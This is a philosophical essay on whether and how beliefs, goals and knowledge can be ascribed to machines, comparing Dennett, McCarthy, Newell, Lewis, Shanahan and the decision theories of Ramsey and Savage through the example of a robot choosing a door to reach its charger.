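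The definition applies to chess too. Dennett noted that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves. In a position with thirty legal moves, recording the next one takes about five bits. If the player's assumptions about belief and desire leave three candidates, fewer than two bits are enough. Recording a computer's move that the player had ruled out takes extra bits, but a strategy that usually works will still shorten the record of a long game. So beliefs can be real patterns in behaviour even when they don't narrow the choice to one move.

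Observers can therefore be right or wrong about whether there is a pattern. Dennett pointed out that if somebody converted a noisy picture of the bars into a string of digits, four dots at a time, most people would see no pattern in it, though the pattern would still be there. An observer can also see a pattern that isn't there, by ascribing beliefs that need so many exceptions that listing the behaviour would be shorter.

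The definition also allows several patterns in the same data. Suppose the door robot chooses between two rooms every evening for 1,000 evenings, and two observers know its battery level and the temperature of each room. One says that the robot wants to charge whenever its battery is low, and is wrong on 50 evenings. The other says that it wants to be in the warmer room, and is wrong on 60 evenings, mostly different ones. Listing all the robot's choices takes 1,000 bits, while listing the exceptions takes about 500 bits for the first observer and 600 for the second. Either observer can therefore add a rule to the exceptions and still use far fewer than 1,000 bits. By Dennett's definition both patterns are real, although the observers ascribe different desires to the robot and will sometimes make different predictions.

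McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that one can split any set of data into a pattern and a remainder in endlessly many ways, by choosing any string of the right length and calling whatever is left over noise. Scientists do find several patterns in the same data. Measurements of sea height show a bulge at the equator, which oceanographers attribute to the earth's rotation. They also show that the sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the earth, and they show smaller differences caused by tides, currents and weather. McAllister concludes that Dennett's criteria (economy of description and whether a pattern carries over to new cases) cannot separate the patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that don't, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

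Economy does exclude most arbitrary splits as descriptions. If we subtract a random string from the data, we have to record both the string and an equally messy remainder, which saves nothing. But many patterns survive, and a description's length depends partly on the language we write it in. For beliefs, this matters most when the surviving patterns conflict. The patterns in the sea don't conflict, because rotation and tides both affect its height. Likewise, the robot might want both warmth and a charge. But it can't want both to charge and to avoid charging on the same evening, in the sense of wanting that would explain a single choice of room.

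If beliefs are real patterns, an observer could know some facts about them. For example, an observer could know that ascribing a desire to charge shortens the record of what the robot did and continues to predict what it does on new evenings. It is harder to say that the robot *really* wants to charge when a rival account does nearly as well. Dennett's definition counts both patterns as real and does not require us to choose between them.

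### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy thought his reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to Dennett's, but he wanted criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines. He suspected that Dennett credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about the position in front of them and almost none about chess in general, which accounted for many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished believing a law of logic from using it. A program may regularly infer Q from P and "if P then Q" without being able to represent any statement about that rule. These are sensible warnings about the intentional stance, because a player who starts from what an opponent ought to believe will tend to ascribe general principles to a program that has none, and will then expect better moves than it makes.

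McCarthy's best-known example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about other matters, such as whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept of "too cold" to believe that the room is too cold, because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

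He chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. He considered the ascription legitimate but admitted that it was hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without it. Ascription is most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely, although it is easiest to justify for simple machines whose structure we know. He still saw a modest benefit in ascribing beliefs and a goal to thermostats, because the same ones describe all models, even though different models measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms.

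If someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help whoever has to repair it. He argued that we may think of the device as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. Whether we ascribe knowledge to the device then depends on what it is for, as well as on what it does.

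### Judging a whole set of beliefs

For a machine of known structure, an engineer can write a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, B pairs each of three states with one sentence. But a B written for one machine does not work for another, and McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single formula that would give the beliefs of any machine in any world. He instead proposed a test of ascriptions, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. A good account may ascribe false beliefs, as long as we would expect such a machine to have them. Logicians call this a second-order definition because it applies to predicates such as B and not directly to machines.

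The test applies to all of a machine's beliefs together. They should include the obvious consequences of one another and be as consistent as possible. New beliefs should follow plausibly from old ones, or come from observation or from what someone tells the machine. The machine should believe what it asserts unless it has a reason to lie. McCarthy treated goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...". He preferred ascriptions under which the machine more often does what it believes will achieve its goals.

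He also preferred an account that ascribes only some of the beliefs another does, provided it explains all the same outputs and changes of state. This rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. Somebody could say that a stone wants to stay where it is and believes that lying still is the best way to do so, but an account that ascribes no beliefs explains the stone just as well.

Most of these requirements don't mention goals, so they look like the start of a separate definition of belief, but McCarthy did not claim that they were enough and presented goals as a way to strengthen the test. The full test, like Dennett's procedure, applies to belief, desire and rationality together. David Lewis had developed a general method for joint definitions of this kind.

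More than one account may pass the test. McCarthy's rule was that a machine believes p if every reasonably good account ascribes p to it. The robot that opened the wrong door may be misinformed about the charger, or may want to avoid it. If both accounts pass, we can't use the rule to ascribe to the robot any belief about which door the charger is behind. That seems wrong for a robot with a map of the building. But McCarthy wanted an account to explain changes inside the machine as well as its behaviour, so an engineer who could read the map could probably reject one of the two accounts.

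He thought such ties would be rare in practice, and compared the problem to breaking a code. Nobody proves that the solution to a long cryptogram is unique, but people almost never find two. But he admitted it would be embarrassing if a program stored its beliefs explicitly as sentences and a completely different set of beliefs passed his test.

McCarthy also proposed that some concepts have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory, which bears on whether belief and desire are independent. In his example, a quantity u depends on x, y and z. It equals 3 when all of them are 1, and 5 when x is 2 and the others are still 1. Within the theory, it is true that if x were 2, u would be 5, because we change x and hold y and z fixed. In the world, changing x might also change y, and then u might not be 5.

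Suppose a theory of a robot lists its belief and its goal as separate items, so that we can change one and keep the other fixed. In that theory, "If it had believed that the charger was behind A, it would have opened A" is true. But the robot itself may not be built that way. If training had produced a network in which every change to the belief also disturbed the goal, the two would be separate only in our theory. McCarthy accepted that a useful concept like deliberate action may seem to disappear when someone tries to define it by states of the world.

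### Where Newell and Dennett disagreed

Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same systems and that rationality played the same central role in both accounts. He matched the intentional stance to the knowledge level, and what Dennett called the subpersonal stance to the level of programs. He complained, among other things, that Dennett had not done the technical work of explaining how programs realise beliefs and desires, and had talked about intentions without mentioning knowledge.

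Newell also placed Dennett in a tradition going back to Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that the mental is distinguished from the physical by states that are *about* something, such as hopes and expectations. In that tradition, anyone who regarded a system as physical could not also ascribe such states to it. Newell praised Dennett for "jettisoning" this separation. Young and West, in comparing the two, reverse Newell's meaning when they quote him as saying that the intentional stance is "unalterably separated from the physical". In Newell's address, those words describe the older doctrine that Dennett gave up.

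Newell and Dennett's real disagreement was over whether levels belong to nature or to the observer. The mild realism of Dennett's *Real Patterns*, published a decade after Newell was writing, narrows their disagreement. Both held that an observer chooses whether to look for beliefs but not whether the search will succeed. For Newell, though, success would show a distinct level of organisation, whereas for Dennett it would show only that the description saves enough effort.

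Neither of them explained what makes an internal state be about a charger. Newell admitted that the knowledge level assumes this without explaining it. He left the explanation to the symbol level and the mechanisms beneath it, which let a symbol stand for something outside the machine. Without such an explanation, someone might suspect that the symbols are about chargers only because we read them that way.

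### Are the beliefs only in the interpreter?

Luis Pineda holds roughly this view in *The Mode of Computing*, where he reinterprets Newell's hierarchy so that the knowledge level consists of human knowledge. On this view, the machine manipulates symbols, and the people who build and use it give the symbols their meaning. Dennett attributed to the philosopher Richard Rorty the related position that the pattern of belief is only in the eyes of the beholders.

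The view is plausible for a pocket calculator. Its display means a sum of money to one user and a distance to another, and nothing in the calculator makes one reading more correct than the other. The view is less plausible for the door robot, whose map guides it around the building even when nobody is watching. If an engineer decided to read "charger behind A" as a statement about the weather, the robot would still go to A when it needed to charge.

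The view that a knowledge level exists only because someone interprets a system also leads to an infinite regress. In Newell's theory, only an agent can ascribe knowledge, so the observer must have a knowledge level too, which requires another observer, and so on. A defender can stop the regress by saying that human knowledge does not depend on interpretation, but must then explain why a machine could never have that kind of knowledge.

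McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs is useful even to those who know exactly how their world works. He imagined a world based on the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. People have shown that such a grid can contain computers, so he imagined robots in it that knew all the rules and the exact starting state. They still could not simulate the world fast enough to predict what would happen. No method could predict every possible arrangement ahead of time, because a robot could then use it to predict its own next action and do something else. So McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots.

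He said he had no idea how to prove this. His argument does show that perfect knowledge of physics would not remove the need for shortcuts, but it doesn't show that beliefs and purposes are the shortcuts that would work.

### Belief as a question about words

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, has tried to avoid the question of what beliefs really are. In an earlier paper, he wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything", which some readers took to mean that such systems only predict text and so could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he had been writing about how words are used, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. When he says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that it is not always appropriate to say a model "believes" something when we would say so of a person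 who made the same statement.

Shanahan ranks systems by how many caveats the word "belief" needs when applied to them. The bare model is at the bottom. It is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Shanahan thinks it reasonable to say that such a model encodes knowledge but misleading to say that it has beliefs, because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. This reverses the usual order in philosophy, where knowing something requires believing it. It also ties belief to action more closely than it ties knowledge, which makes belief harder to define on its own.

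A chatbot adds two loops to a language model, one that repeatedly picks a next token to build up a reply and another that takes turns with the user. These loops give it behaviour, and Shanahan finds it natural to say that ChatGPT knows you are a computer scientist but thinks you wrote a paper that you didn't write. He compares this way of talking to Dennett's intentional stance and considers it loose. If someone asks a simple chatbot whether a particular pot is full of water, it can't go and look. For Shanahan, the word "belief" originally belongs in talk about creatures that find things out by interacting with the world and change what they do and say as a result. Using the word requires less caution as a system gains vision, the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a robotic or virtual body.

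Dennett would probably resist the word "loose". By his definition, if attributing beliefs to a chatbot makes its replies much easier to predict, there is a real pattern in those replies, whether or not the chatbot has a body. McCarthy's test is also easier for chatbots to meet, because it lets a machine acquire beliefs from what people tell it. A chatbot that learns from its user that the pot is empty, and then advises filling it before lighting the stove, has done part of what Shanahan asks for, though it had to rely on the user's report. Many chatbots can now also examine a photograph of the pot, which by Shanahan's own ordering makes it somewhat more reasonable to call what they report a belief.

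## Does defining the three together make them empty?

Newell, Dennett and McCarthy all define what a system knows or believes partly by what it wants and how sensibly it acts. A critic could object that such definitions are empty. The objection is easiest to explain for Newell, because he defined each term explicitly.

Newell defines knowledge using the principle of rationality, which an observer can apply only by knowing what the agent knows and what its goals are. But a goal, according to Newell, is "simply more knowledge". It consists of knowledge of the desired state, knowledge that the agent desires it, and knowledge of related matters such as useful methods and earlier attempts. So explaining what it means for the door robot to know that the charger is behind A requires referring to the robot's goals, which consist only of more knowledge and an unexplained desire.

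Newell also wrote that knowledge is "that which makes the principle of rationality work as a law of behavior". If so, it is hard to see how any behaviour could falsify the law, because when a prediction fails, the observer can always conclude that they ascribed the wrong knowledge.

Commentators have not made much of this. In a second paper on the theory, Basden (2001) observed that people had used and cited it widely but had criticized it very little. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, a sympathetic review of Newell's work with Herbert Simon, lists the close link between knowledge and rationality as a feature of the theory. He says we can predict what an agent will do from its knowledge and goals, but to attribute knowledge to it we must also assume that the principle of rationality governs it. His example is an agent that may not be interested in winning a game, in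 which case all its knowledge is useless.

That illustration doesn't quite work, because an agent with no interest in winning lacks a goal and may still be perfectly rational. Augusto meant to show what happens when rationality is missing but described a missing goal instead. This mistake is easy to make when none of the terms has its own definition.

The charge of emptiness conflates three complaints that need separate answers: the definitions are circular, they fit any behaviour, and they leave out truth, justification and evidence.

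### Solving for three unknowns

Defining terms through each other can make them empty, but it doesn't have to. A dictionary that explains "large" as "big" and "big" as "large" doesn't help someone who knows neither word. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 also each contain both unknowns, but we can solve them without knowing either number first, and only x = 7 and y = 3 satisfy both. Newell seems to have thought of his definition in a similar way, since he called the principle of rationality "a general functional equation for knowledge". A functional equation is one whose unknown is a function instead of a number.

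The philosopher David Lewis worked out a general method for such cases in "How to Define Theoretical Terms" (1970). Suppose a theory introduces several new terms at once, and we already understand all its other words. Lewis writes the whole theory as one long sentence and replaces each new term with a variable. The sentence then claims only that *some* things are related to one another, and to familiar things, in the ways the theory describes. He defines the new terms as names for whatever things make the sentence true.

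A very small theory of the door robot might go like this:

1. The robot comes to know that the charger is behind A when its camera picks up the charger there.
2. It has the goal of charging from the time its battery runs low until the battery is full.
3. Whenever it has both this knowledge and this goal, its rationality makes it open A.

With variables in place of the three terms, the theory becomes:

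1. The robot enters state x when its camera picks up the charger behind A.
2. It is in state y from the time its battery runs low until the battery is full.
3. Whenever it is in both x and y, process z makes it open A.

If we abbreviate these three clauses as T(x, y, z), the definition is:

(knowledge, goal, rationality) = the only (x, y, z) for which T(x, y, z) is true.

Suppose an engineer opens the robot and finds a memory cell that the camera switches on, a flag that the battery monitor raises, and a routine that reads both and moves the arm. If nothing else in the robot fits the clauses, the robot knows that the charger is behind A when the cell is on, it has the goal of charging when the flag is up, and the routine is its rationality. Knowledge still depends on goals, because x and y both appear in clause 3. But the engineer could apply the definition without already knowing what a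 goal is, so the definition is not circular.

The method works only if there is exactly one solution. In the 1970 paper, Lewis held that if several different sets of things satisfy a theory, its terms name nothing. But he allowed the terms of a slightly false theory to name whatever comes closest to satisfying it, provided that it fits well enough and nothing else fits equally well. For example, if the camera sometimes misses the charger, clause 1 is false, but the memory cell still fits it better than anything else does.

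We need clauses 1 and 2 to get a single solution. Clause 3, which is roughly Newell's principle of rationality, requires only that two states together make the robot open A. Without clauses 1 and 2, we could just as well call the flag the knowledge and the memory cell the goal. To tell knowledge from goals, we also need the connections to the camera and the battery, which we can describe without using any of the three terms.

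Newell's account included more than the principle of rationality. He also held that an agent's actions can add to its knowledge, and that a goal is what the agent strives to realise. The first claim is useful because it connects knowledge to what the agent encounters, but the second is less useful, since striving is already a kind of wanting.

Newell said that his equation has many solutions, including logics, models and pictures. This need not violate Lewis's condition, because a map and a list of directions are different symbol systems, but either could give the robot the same knowledge of where the charger is. A problem does arise when different combinations of knowledge and goals fit the same agent, as they do for the robot at the wrong door.

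Newell would probably have rejected the engineer's conclusion, since he denied that any physical structure is the knowledge. Lewis's method can accommodate his view if we let the variables stand for ascriptions, so that x is the list of everything an observer says the agent knows. But then the candidates include every list anyone could write, rather than just the handful of parts inside the robot, so it is much harder to ensure that only one fits.

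### The footnote on utility

*Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies* interprets Newell's concept of knowledge as a state variable that a modeller imputes to an agent to explain its behaviour. It is legitimate to impute a quantity that nobody can observe directly. But a model with enough adjustable quantities will fit any data, and a modeller who can adjust both the agent's knowledge and its goals has a great many such quantities.

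Newell ran into this problem when he considered whether any principle of rationality could always determine what an agent does. In a footnote, he rejected decision theory as a candidate. In decision theory, we give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and predict that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility. Newell argued that such systems only appear to have the right property, because they don't connect actions to goals through the agent's knowledge of its environment. He thought it "abandons the enterprise" to credit the agent instead with a complete set of preferences that "directly specify all action selections" in every combination of circumstances.

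The door robot shows why. Suppose its battery is either low or full, and the charger is behind either door A or door B. That makes four situations, and the robot can open A or B in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. For any of these policies, an observer can write a table that gives a utility of 1 to the door the robot opens in each situation and 0 to the other door. The robot then maximises its utility whatever it does. If it avoids the charger every time its battery is low, the table records a preference for doing that. The table has four entries, as many as a plain list of what the robot does, so by Dennett's standard of economy the observer has found no pattern.

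Now suppose the observer says that the robot can see where the charger is and wants to charge when its battery is low. This description implies what the robot will do in the two low-battery situations, but not in the other two. Only four of the 16 policies fit it, and if the robot follows any of the other 12, the observer is wrong.

Newell's objection seems right about tables of this kind. They are useless because they attach utilities directly to the choices they should explain. But the objection doesn't apply to every use of utility. A decision theorist could give the robot a utility for being charged and, separately, a probability that the charger is behind each door. The robot's choice would then depend on its information as well as its preferences, and the same utilities would have to explain what it does after someone moves the charger.

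According to the footnote, an observer who can choose preferences freely can fit any behaviour. Newell's own definition doesn't prevent this. An observer could say that the robot's goal is to open B whenever its battery is low and the charger is behind A, and that it knows turning B's handle will open it. The principle then yields exactly what the robot does, but the observer has only redescribed that behaviour as a goal.

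Newell didn't want a theory that fits everything, since he presented the princess's choice in Stockton's story as one the knowledge level may be unable to describe. But he also allowed observers to say that an agent prefers one goal to another without basing that preference on a further goal. Once the princess had nodded to indicate a door, an observer could say that she cared more about saving her lover than about spiting her rival, or the other way round, depending on the door. Newell didn't say how many of these preferences an observer may add before giving up on a knowledge-level description.

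Fixing the goals doesn't solve the problem if the observer can still choose what knowledge to attribute to the robot. Suppose we insist that the robot wants to charge when its battery is low. Whenever it opens the wrong door, the observer can say it thought the charger was there, and all 16 policies fit again.

Designers can rule out such excuses by deciding on an agent's knowledge and goals before it acts. Newell described knowledge as a specification of what a symbol structure should be able to do, and Augusto points out that designers can write this specification before any other. Suppose they specify that a robot should know where the charger is and go there when its battery falls below 20 per cent. If the robot opens the wrong door at 10 per cent, it has failed to meet the specification, and its builders can't excuse the failure by claiming that it must have wanted something else. On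 Young and West's pragmatist reading, such a specification has content because people can use it to build, test and repair the machine.

Newell's account of how AI researchers talk suggests another restriction. He explained that when they say a theorem prover knows the distributive law, they mean that they can view some structure in the program as holding the law, and that this structure was involved in selecting the action. Someone who can inspect the program can therefore reject many ascriptions that fit its behaviour. But Newell left this requirement out of his definition, so an observer who has only the definition, and who ascribes knowledge and goals after seeing what the agent did, can still explain any action.

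### A robot that guesses correctly

Lewis's method removes the circularity, and fixing the knowledge and goals in advance prevents the definitions from fitting everything. Neither establishes whether the robot has any reason to think the charger is behind A.

Suppose the robot arrives in a new building, and its map has a blank for the charger's location. A start-up routine fills in blanks at random. It writes "charger behind A", and the charger happens to be there. From then on, the robot opens A and recharges whenever its battery runs low.

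By Newell's definition, this robot knows where the charger is, because an observer who ascribes to it that knowledge and the goal of charging can work out what it will do. It also meets the stricter standard that Newell found in the way AI researchers talk, because a line in its map holds the information and guides its choice of door. But on the traditional analysis of knowledge, the robot has a true belief and doesn't know, because nothing justifies the belief.

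Newell did allow for one kind of luck, in which a rearranged program starts to choose the right action by accident, without anybody having added knowledge to it. The robot with the lucky map is different, because it opens A for the same reason every time, but its map came to be right by accident.

The origin of a belief often makes no difference to predicting what an agent will do next. In Augusto's example, John believes that it is raining, so he will very likely take an umbrella to work, whether he saw the rain from his bedroom window or has no justification for the belief. Augusto thinks that cognitive science needs a concept of knowledge that describes and predicts a system's responses, whatever epistemologists decide. This is a reasonable defence of Newell's definition as a tool for prediction.

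Newell's definition is less satisfactory for someone who wants to learn from the agent. Suppose a visitor needs to borrow the charger and hears that the robot knows, in Newell's sense, that it is behind A. The visitor can predict which door the robot will open when it wants to charge, but can't be sure the charger is there, because knowledge in this sense can be false. The visitor also can't tell whether the robot will still be right tomorrow. A second robot that found the charger with its camera might notice if someone moved the charger to B, whereas the robot with the random map would go on opening A. Under Newell's definition, both robots have the same knowledge of the charger's location before the move, although only the second has any evidence for it.

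Newell replied that AI treats all knowledge as fallible. He thought philosophers were mainly concerned with certainty, namely when we can trust knowledge and whether people are infallible about their own experience. His theory, like AI in general, did not address absolute certainty and was therefore "simply inattentive to some central philosophical concerns".

This reply doesn't answer the complaint, because justification doesn't require certainty. A camera that is wrong one time in a hundred gives the robot fallible evidence about the charger, whereas a routine that picks between two doors at random gives it no evidence, even though it will be right half the time. We can accept that all knowledge is fallible and still distinguish these cases. Nothing about artificial agents prevents this. Augusto (2020), in *Toward a General Theory of Knowledge*, proposes a theory for computer programs that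 requires knowledge to be true and justified, and lists an agent's goals separately.

Lewis's method can't supply a condition that the original theory lacks. The small theory of the robot gives evidence a role, because clause 1 connects x to the camera. But if a random routine switched on the memory cell, the robot would still be in state x, the state that evidence normally produces. Being in that state may be enough for belief. To define knowledge in the philosopher's sense, we would have to add a clause about whether the belief is true and how the robot acquired it on this occasion.

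Leaving out evidence also causes a problem within Newell's theory, because an agent at the knowledge level never loses what it knows. Suppose the robot's map places the charger behind A, but it is actually behind B. The robot opens A, finds an empty room and learns that the charger is not there, but it also still "knows" that it is. Everything follows from a contradiction, so under the principle of rationality the robot must now select every action, and one ordinary mistake has made its behaviour impossible to predict.

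If only truths counted as knowledge, an agent's knowledge could never contradict itself, as long as each truth stated the time it applies to. An agent that can have false knowledge needs a way to give it up, and it must weigh new evidence against old to do that well. Some of the new logics that Newell mentioned allow a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion, but he gave the knowledge level no rule for when an agent should do so. So an account of evidence seems necessary even to predict what a fallible agent will do after it finds out it was wrong.

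### What makes the knowledge about the charger?

Newell conceded that the knowledge level takes for granted that a state can be about something, such as the charger. He left the explanation of this aboutness to the symbol level, where it relies on designation. In an earlier paper that Augusto quotes, Newell defined designation as a relation between a symbol, a thing and a process. The symbol designates the thing if the process's behaviour depends on the thing when the process takes the symbol as input.

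On Newell's account, the planner's behaviour can depend on a charger behind a closed door through an earlier event. For example, the robot might see the charger on Monday and record its location in its map. On Tuesday the planner might read that record and open A, so its behaviour on Tuesday would depend on where the charger was on Monday.

The random map fails this test. The routine would have been just as likely to write "charger behind A" if the charger had been behind B, so what the planner does with that line doesn't depend on where the charger is. If we apply the definition strictly, the line doesn't designate the charger's location. Newell's definition of knowledge omits the connection to evidence, but the account of aboutness he left to the symbol level would then restore part of it.

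But that seems too strict, since most people would say that the robot has a belief about where the charger is and that the belief happens to be true. Under an earlier, more lenient definition by Newell and Simon, an expression designates an object if it lets the system either affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The random line could meet this definition because it leads the robot to the charger. As Augusto presents them, neither definition is meant to separate knowledge from luck, and the same line in the map may meet one but not the other.

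Basden complained that Newell had interwoven aboutness and rational behaviour so closely that readers could not tell how they were related. He described a debate in which one side concentrated on aboutness and the other on rationality, and asked whether either concept needs the other. Newell defined designation in terms of a process and its behaviour, without mentioning goals, which suggests part of an answer. If designation makes the line in the map about the charger, the line can be about the charger whatever the robot's goals are.

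This explanation is incomplete for systems without obvious symbols. Basden noted that neural networks work below the level of symbols but can produce results that are meaningful at the knowledge level. Under Newell's theory, an observer could ascribe knowledge about chargers to such a network if that made its behaviour predictable, but an explanation based on symbols would not show why the network's internal states are about chargers.

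## Can behaviour alone tell knowledge, goals and rationality apart?

We can observe what a machine does even when nobody can find symbols inside it. Decision theorists have long tried to infer what an agent believes and wants from its choices. They mostly had people in mind, but their methods need only a record of choices, so we can try them on the door robot.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in the state of the world that would produce it:

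EU(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

Here p(s) is the agent's credence that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of action a in that state. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.8 that the charger is behind A and 0.2 that it is behind B. Charging is worth 1 to it in either room, and an empty room is worth 0. Opening A has an expected utility of 0.8 and opening B has 0.2, so the robot opens A.

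That calculation runs from credences and utilities to a choice. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each found a way to run it backwards.

### From choices to credences

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey started with gambles that give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he used preferences between such gambles to find propositions that the agent thinks are as likely to be true as false, and that are "ethically neutral", meaning that their truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself. He used these propositions to measure the agent's utilities, then used the utilities to measure its credences.

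We might offer the robot a choice between two gambles on a coin toss, with a spare battery supplying the prize. The first gives a full charge on heads and nothing on tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If the robot prefers a full charge to nothing but is indifferent between the gambles, we conclude that its credence in heads is 0.5. We set the utility of a full charge at 1 and of nothing at 0, so each gamble has a utility of 0.5. If the robot is indifferent between either gamble and a third of a charge for certain, then a third of a charge also has a utility of 0.5. Further gambles with a third of a charge as a prize let us find outcomes with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and so on until we have a fine scale.

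Now we offer a full charge if the charger is behind A and nothing if it isn't. If the robot is indifferent between this gamble and a certain outcome worth 0.8, then

0.8 = p(A) × 1 + (1 − p(A)) × 0,

so its credence that the charger is behind A is 0.8.

Ramsey's method assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that the method also assumes the agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The method needs ethically neutral propositions too, although Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem that doesn't require them.

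In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived credences before utilities, starting from preferences between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* lists his first two axioms. The first says that the agent can rank any two acts and that its rankings are transitive. The second, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, only their outcomes in the other states affect which act the agent prefers. The third and fourth axioms require, roughly, that the agent rank outcomes the same way in every state, and that the prize not affect which event it would rather bet on. Other axioms guarantee that the agent isn't indifferent to everything and that events can be divided as finely as we like.

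We can offer the robot a battery if the charger is behind door A, or a battery if it is behind door B. If the robot prefers the first bet, we infer that it thinks door A is more likely. To measure its credence, we add a lottery for the same battery, with 100 tickets that the robot considers equally likely to win. If it prefers the bet on A to 79 tickets, but prefers 81 tickets to the bet on A, its credence in A is about 0.8. Savage proved that any agent that satisfies his axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, for some credences and utilities. He also appeared to have proved that only one set of credences fits the agent's choices.

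### Two robots that always choose alike

A second robot has a credence of 0.5 that the charger is behind door A and 0.5 that it is behind door B. Charging is worth 1.6 to this robot behind A but only 0.4 behind B, perhaps because it is designed to stay warm and B is cold. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for opening A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for opening B, the same as the first robot's.

Offering the robots more options doesn't help. Suppose both can also stay in the corridor and use a small solar panel, which is worth 0.5 to the first robot wherever the charger is. If the panel is worth 0.8 to the second robot when the charger is behind A and 0.2 when it is behind B, its expected utility is 0.5 for both robots. In general, we can replace the credences p with any other credences q that give no state a probability of zero, as long as we multiply every utility in state s by p(s)/q(s). Each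 product of credence and utility stays the same, so all the choices do too. For example, credences of 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B lead to the same choices if charging is worth 80 when the charger is behind A and about 0.2 when it is behind B.

New evidence doesn't help tell the robots apart either. Suppose a sensor that is right nine times out of ten indicates door B. The first robot's weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B. The second robot's become 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.08 and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. Both switch to opening B, although the first now has a credence of about 0.69 that the charger is there and the second has 0.9.

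Savage's uniqueness result holds only if we consider utilities that are the same in every state. Exactly one set of credences goes with such utilities, but to call those credences the robot's own, we have to assume that charging really is worth the same to it in either room. Savage's third and fourth axioms don't guarantee this, because they are about preferences. Both robots satisfy them, because both prefer charging to not charging wherever the charger is. Baccelli (2019) concludes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that choices identify credence and utility only as a pair, and that we can't tell from the choices which pair is correct.

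Baccelli shows that the problem affects Ramsey's coin too. The robot that doesn't mind whether it wins its prize on heads or tails might have a credence of 1/3 in heads, if prizes are worth twice as much to it on heads as on tails. We can rule this out by declaring the coin ethically neutral, but that amounts to assuming the conclusion.

Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in a letter. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

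We can accept this ambiguity too for some purposes because, as Tsakas points out, both sets of numbers give the same predictions about the choices we derived them from. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the belief for something else. For example, a visitor who wants to borrow the charger should care whether the robot's credence in A is 0.8 or 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* go further and allow that an agent might satisfy all of Savage's axioms while its preferences have little to do with its actual beliefs and desires. The notes still favour the ordinary reading as the best explanation of the choices. That seems fair for the first robot, which simply likes electricity, but it is a judgement about what robots are likely to want, and we can't derive it from the choices.

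### Finding a belief through something the agent doesn't care about

Tsakas proposes a way round the problem. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed but may recover within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, so her willingness to buy insurance depends both on how likely she thinks recovery is and on how much she would value the money in each case. Suppose she is indifferent about paying $10,000 for a policy that pays out $100,000 if he remains paralysed. Her credence in his recovery is 0.9 if money is worth the same to her in both cases, but about 0.82 if it is worth twice as much when he recovers.

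Now suppose her husband takes part in a drug trial, and she knows he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. Her bets can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Suppose these credences are 0.8 and 0.4. Weighted by how likely she thinks he is to recover or not, they have to average 0.5, her overall credence that he got the drug. The weights must then be 0.25 and 0.75, so her credence that he will recover is 0.25. It follows that her credence that he will recover if he got the placebo is 0.1, which is what it would have been if there had been no trial.

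The method would distinguish our two robots. Before the sensor gives its reading, the first robot has a credence of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 that it will indicate B, and the second has a credence of 0.5. If we knew which figure was right, we could work out the robot's credence about the charger. But we can't get the figure from the robot's bets on the sensor, because the reading is correlated with the charger's location, which the robot may care about. We need some other reason to think that the robot accepts a publicly known frequency. Tsakas acknowledges this and compares his method to the use of instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend.

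Another approach is to let the agent influence the state of the world. If we offer to put the charger behind whichever door the robot names, the first robot won't care which, whereas the second will name A. Some decision theorists have held that choices can reveal beliefs only in situations like this, but Baccelli disagrees, arguing that some alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to the problem. All these methods assume that the agent's choices fit its credences and utilities in a known way, which isn't true of a machine with a faulty planner.

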